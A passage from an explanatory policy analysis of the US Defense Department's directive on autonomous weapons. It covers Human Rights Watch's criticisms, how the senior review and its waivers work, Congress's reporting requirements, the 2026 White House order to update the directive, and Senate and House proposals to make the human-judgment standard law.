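Human Rights Watch's strongest complaint is probably the lack of transparency. At the January 2023 briefing, it asked whether any weapon had gone through the senior review, and an official declined to comment on individual systems. It also wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs that review.

The standing working group that the Pentagon created in 2023 partly answers the second question, because a military service can ask it for advice on that question. The 2023 version also calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt. But everyone in the working group must be a federal employee or on active duty, and the directive does not require the group to publish anything. Congress has since required reports to its own committees, which provide some oversight but not the public transparency the outside groups wanted.

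Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the flowchart and working group made the review easier to carry out without adding major new limits. The groups suspected that an easier review could speed up the development of autonomous weapons. They asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and they asked the United States to adopt prohibitions in national law and work for a treaty.

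The treaty demand reflects a disagreement that better drafting can't settle. According to the 2023 glossary, minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The groups replied that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that targets people or lacks meaningful human control.

### What Human Rights Watch has said since

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. On March 3, Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the judgment standard.

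It had not. The Department of War (2026) memo mentions neither the directive nor human judgment. Three weeks after the article, the Congressional Research Service still described the standard as current policy.

A better reason for concern is that the memo creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", and lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. The directive is a non-statutory requirement, but it is unclear whether the board could use this power to skip the senior review, because the directive reserves that waiver for the Deputy Secretary.

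Human Rights Watch does not appear to have published a review of the update that the president ordered in June. The order calls for a directive that respects the chain of command, followed by annual reviews, and doesn't mention human judgment. The order's 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to be public, so the objections to the 2023 text still apply. In November, Human Rights Watch again called for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

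Human Rights Watch's most relevant recent work, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers software that recommends targets to people rather than autonomous weapons. The briefing, prepared for UN talks in June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The organization argues that users tend to defer to a machine's output and often can't tell how the software reached it or whether the data behind it were any good.

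The 2023 version doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, which would seem to exclude software that only recommends targets. If an operator accepts such a recommendation and fires a homing missile, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. It needs no senior review, however little thought the operator gave the choice. Neither review of the directive explored this weakness.

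## Does the directive restrict the development of autonomous weapons?

The 2023 directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires the services to get approval from three senior officials before developing some of them. The Pentagon won't disclose which weapons, if any, have gone through this review, so it is hard to say how much the requirement has restricted development.

Some people believe, as Human Rights Watch did in 2013, that the directive bars lethal autonomous weapons or at least delays them. Others think it only adds a procedure. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who supports a ban, argues that the directive makes such weapons easier to build.

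### A ban or a delay?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote in its March 2026 primer that, "[c]ontrary to a number of news reports," US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons. The text supports this, since neither version of the directive makes refusal the senior reviewers' default.

The directive more plausibly delays development. A weapon that needs the senior review can't enter formal development until all three officials agree, so any one of them can block it unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. Neither version of the directive sets a deadline for their decision. Program managers therefore have a reason to choose a semi-autonomous design over an autonomous one, even if the officials would eventually have approved the autonomous one.

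The review doesn't delay all work on autonomous weapons. It comes before formal development, so the services can do research and early experiments without it. They also don't need it for the supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles, which are the US military's longest-running use of autonomy.

### Only a procedure?

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2022 that confusion about the policy was still widespread. Allen, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argued that the directive sets up a process for approving autonomous weapons and does not prohibit them. Michael Horowitz and CRS take the same view.

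Horowitz's office wrote the 2023 version of the directive, and Paul Scharre led the drafting of the 2012 version. Both are well placed to know what the drafters meant, but they also have a stake in the policy looking sensible. CRS, which has no such stake, reaches the same conclusion about the law.

Calling the directive "only a procedure" is nearly right as a description of the law, but it leaves out the rules on testing, interfaces and limits of time and area, which a weapon has to meet no matter who approves it. CRS adds that a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because it has learned from new data.

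But officials can satisfy all these rules and still approve an autonomous weapon that finds and attacks people. In that sense, the directive restricts how the Pentagon builds autonomous weapons much more than which ones it builds.

### An easier path?

Gubrud argues that the directive gives autonomous weapons a route to official certification, which a cautious bureaucracy might otherwise never have offered. Gubrud also argues that it lets the services build very capable weapons without the senior review by calling them "semi-autonomous".

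The certification argument depends on what would have happened without the directive. A service could in principle have built an autonomous weapon with only the ordinary checks, in which case the directive is an obstacle. In practice, officers might have avoided such a weapon because nobody could tell them whether it was allowed. Three signatures from the top of the department would settle that question and protect the program manager if something later went wrong. The 2023 changes make this more likely to matter because they added a working group to "facilitate" the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

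Gubrud's argument about semi-autonomous weapons is stronger. Two drones could have the same airframe, sensors and warhead. One finds enemy radars, ranks them and attacks the one it ranks highest. The other also finds and ranks radars, but waits for an operator to pick one from its list. Only the first needs the senior review, although the technical difference between them may be just a few lines of software.

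The 2023 version closes part of this gap by requiring the review for a semi-autonomous weapon that also has an autonomous mode, even if the manufacturer promises that nobody will use that mode. A weapon also loses its exemption if a later software update adds an autonomous mode.

But by then the military may have bought thousands of the drones and trained its crews on them. The reviewers would be judging a small change to a familiar weapon, perhaps during a war in which the enemy was jamming the drones' radio links. Refusing would be much harder than refusing a proposal on paper. Gubrud is wrong if he means that the directive lets autonomous weapons skip the review, but he is right that it lets the services develop and buy weapons that are nearly autonomous before the review takes place.

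### The record of reviews

How much the directive restricts development in practice depends on what the services have proposed and how the reviewers have responded, and very little of that is public.

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review in the seven years since the directive was first issued. The services may not have proposed any weapon that needed it, or they may have proposed some and classified them as semi-autonomous. The 2012 version made that classification easier because it didn't define a "specific target group".

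If the services avoided the review by how they classified their weapons, the directive restricted them very little. If they never proposed a weapon that needed review, the directive may have deterred them, particularly if program managers shared the confusion Allen described and thought the policy was a ban. But they may also not have wanted such a weapon. The software of the 2010s was poor at recognizing targets in cluttered places, and American forces were mostly fighting opponents who couldn't jam their communications. One would expect a count of zero in each case.

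Human Rights Watch found in January 2023 that officials had stopped giving even a count of the reviews. That November, the Associated Press asked about the reviews in connection with Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

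CRS has also become more guarded about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. In 2022 its primer said that the country did not have them in its inventory. By early 2025 it said that the country was "not known" to have them. The March 2026 edition says that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the United States is developing or has developed them.

It is possible to read too much into these changes, because CRS does not explain them and the newest wording is compatible with an inventory of zero. The same edition says that these weapons are "not yet in widespread development". Still, CRS no longer makes the flat denial it made in 2022.

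The denial also covered fewer weapons than it seemed to, because CRS used "lethal autonomous weapon systems" only for weapons with no human supervisor. That definition excludes the Navy's Phalanx gun, even in its automatic mode.

More recent evidence shows the Pentagon's plans but not what it has approved. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations. The 2023 directive has not stopped the department from planning for uncrewed weapons on a very large scale. But many drones are remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, so the size of these plans doesn't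 show how many weapons would need the senior review.

### What Congress has a right to know

Congress did not write the directive, but since 2023 it has used its yearly defense act, the National Defense Authorization Act, to find out how the Pentagon applies it. Each of the last three acts added a duty:

| Defense act | What the Pentagon must tell the defense committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with an explanation | Within 30 days of the change |
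| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver, with the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last | Within 30 days of the waiver |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The yearly report is the most likely place to learn whether any weapon has passed the senior review, so some members of Congress may already know.

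None of these duties lets Congress block a weapon or a waiver. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the newest duty requires the Pentagon to state how long it expects a waiver to last, but not to tell Congress if it later extends the waiver. A waiver for an emergency could continue for years after the emergency ended. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring a new notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

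### How durable is the rule?

The directive has lasted fourteen years under presidents of both parties, a long time for a policy that the department can rewrite on its own. Other executive rules on military AI have not lasted as long. President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, rescinded President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance.

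In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update to the directive rather than rescinding it. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI, a requirement that could lead to different kinds of changes.

Parts of that policy favor speed. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". An official who considered the senior review a barrier could cite this language to justify shortening it. But the memorandum also calls for "rigorous" testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, and it criticizes foreign competitors for using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Dropping the American commitment to human judgment would seem inconsistent with that criticism.

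The Pentagon's priorities make a looser version of the directive more likely. Basumallik and colleagues note that Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo said "speed wins" and ranked the risks of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment".

A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rushed update. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker testing could lead to friendly fire, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country if an accident happened there. An enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. Gallego did not ask the Pentagon to give up autonomous weapons. His argument is useful to the directive's supporters because it appeals to officials who care more about military advantage than about humanitarian law.

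As of December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, no new version appears to be public, so it is unknown whether the next one will keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress, but not the public, of a change, although the Pentagon published both earlier versions. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new policy on military AI may never become public.

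### The Senate's attempt to make it law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would make the judgment standard much harder to remove. It would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft essentially bans using AI to apply lethal force without such judgment. The headline refers to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which drew new attention to the directive earlier in the year.

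The draft also describes what the standard requires in more detail than the directive does. As the Arms Control Association summarizes it, covered systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
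- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

Some of these items go well beyond the 2023 directive. Horowitz's future air-to-air missile can pass under the directive even though nobody can call it back. It would fail the Senate bill's requirements for supervision and manual control if those mean a live link to an operator. In that case, the bill would come close to requiring Article 36's "meaningful human control", even though it uses the Pentagon's vocabulary.

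The effect will depend heavily on the final wording and on which systems are exempt. The requirement for a way to end the missile's operation changes little if a timer that disarms the missile is enough to meet it.

The draft largely follows a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text released by Senator Coons's office (2026) would have the Secretary categorize each system by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to the department's personnel and to civilians. Officials could then use evidence about those risks to argue over what level is "appropriate," though the bill wouldn't settle what the word means. A weapon that puts more civilians at risk would presumably need more human judgment, whatever its military value.

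The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. The only machine decisions it categorically prohibited were those to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association points out that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have to take on this demanding new work with much less money.

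Basumallik and colleagues found that the draft law does not directly address the Deputy Secretary's existing power to waive the senior review, so it is unclear whether that power would survive. If it did, the review could be waived under the law just as it can under the directive. In other respects, a statute would be much stronger than the directive. A new Secretary could not delete the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon's "Barrier Removal Board" could not waive it, because the board can waive only non-statutory requirements.

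The House draft is less prescriptive than the Senate's and leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy and requires the new version to preserve commanders' responsibility for the use of force, with procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends it. Basumallik and colleagues see a risk that a prescriptive law like the Senate's would become outdated, and suggest that it could expire after one or two years so that Congress has to review it.

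The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. A motion to bring the Senate committee's version to the floor failed, 50 to 46. By September 18 the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text and might do so without a Senate floor vote, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). As of December 5, 2026, no agreed text appears to be public, and it is unknown whether the final bill will include the Senate's language on human judgment.
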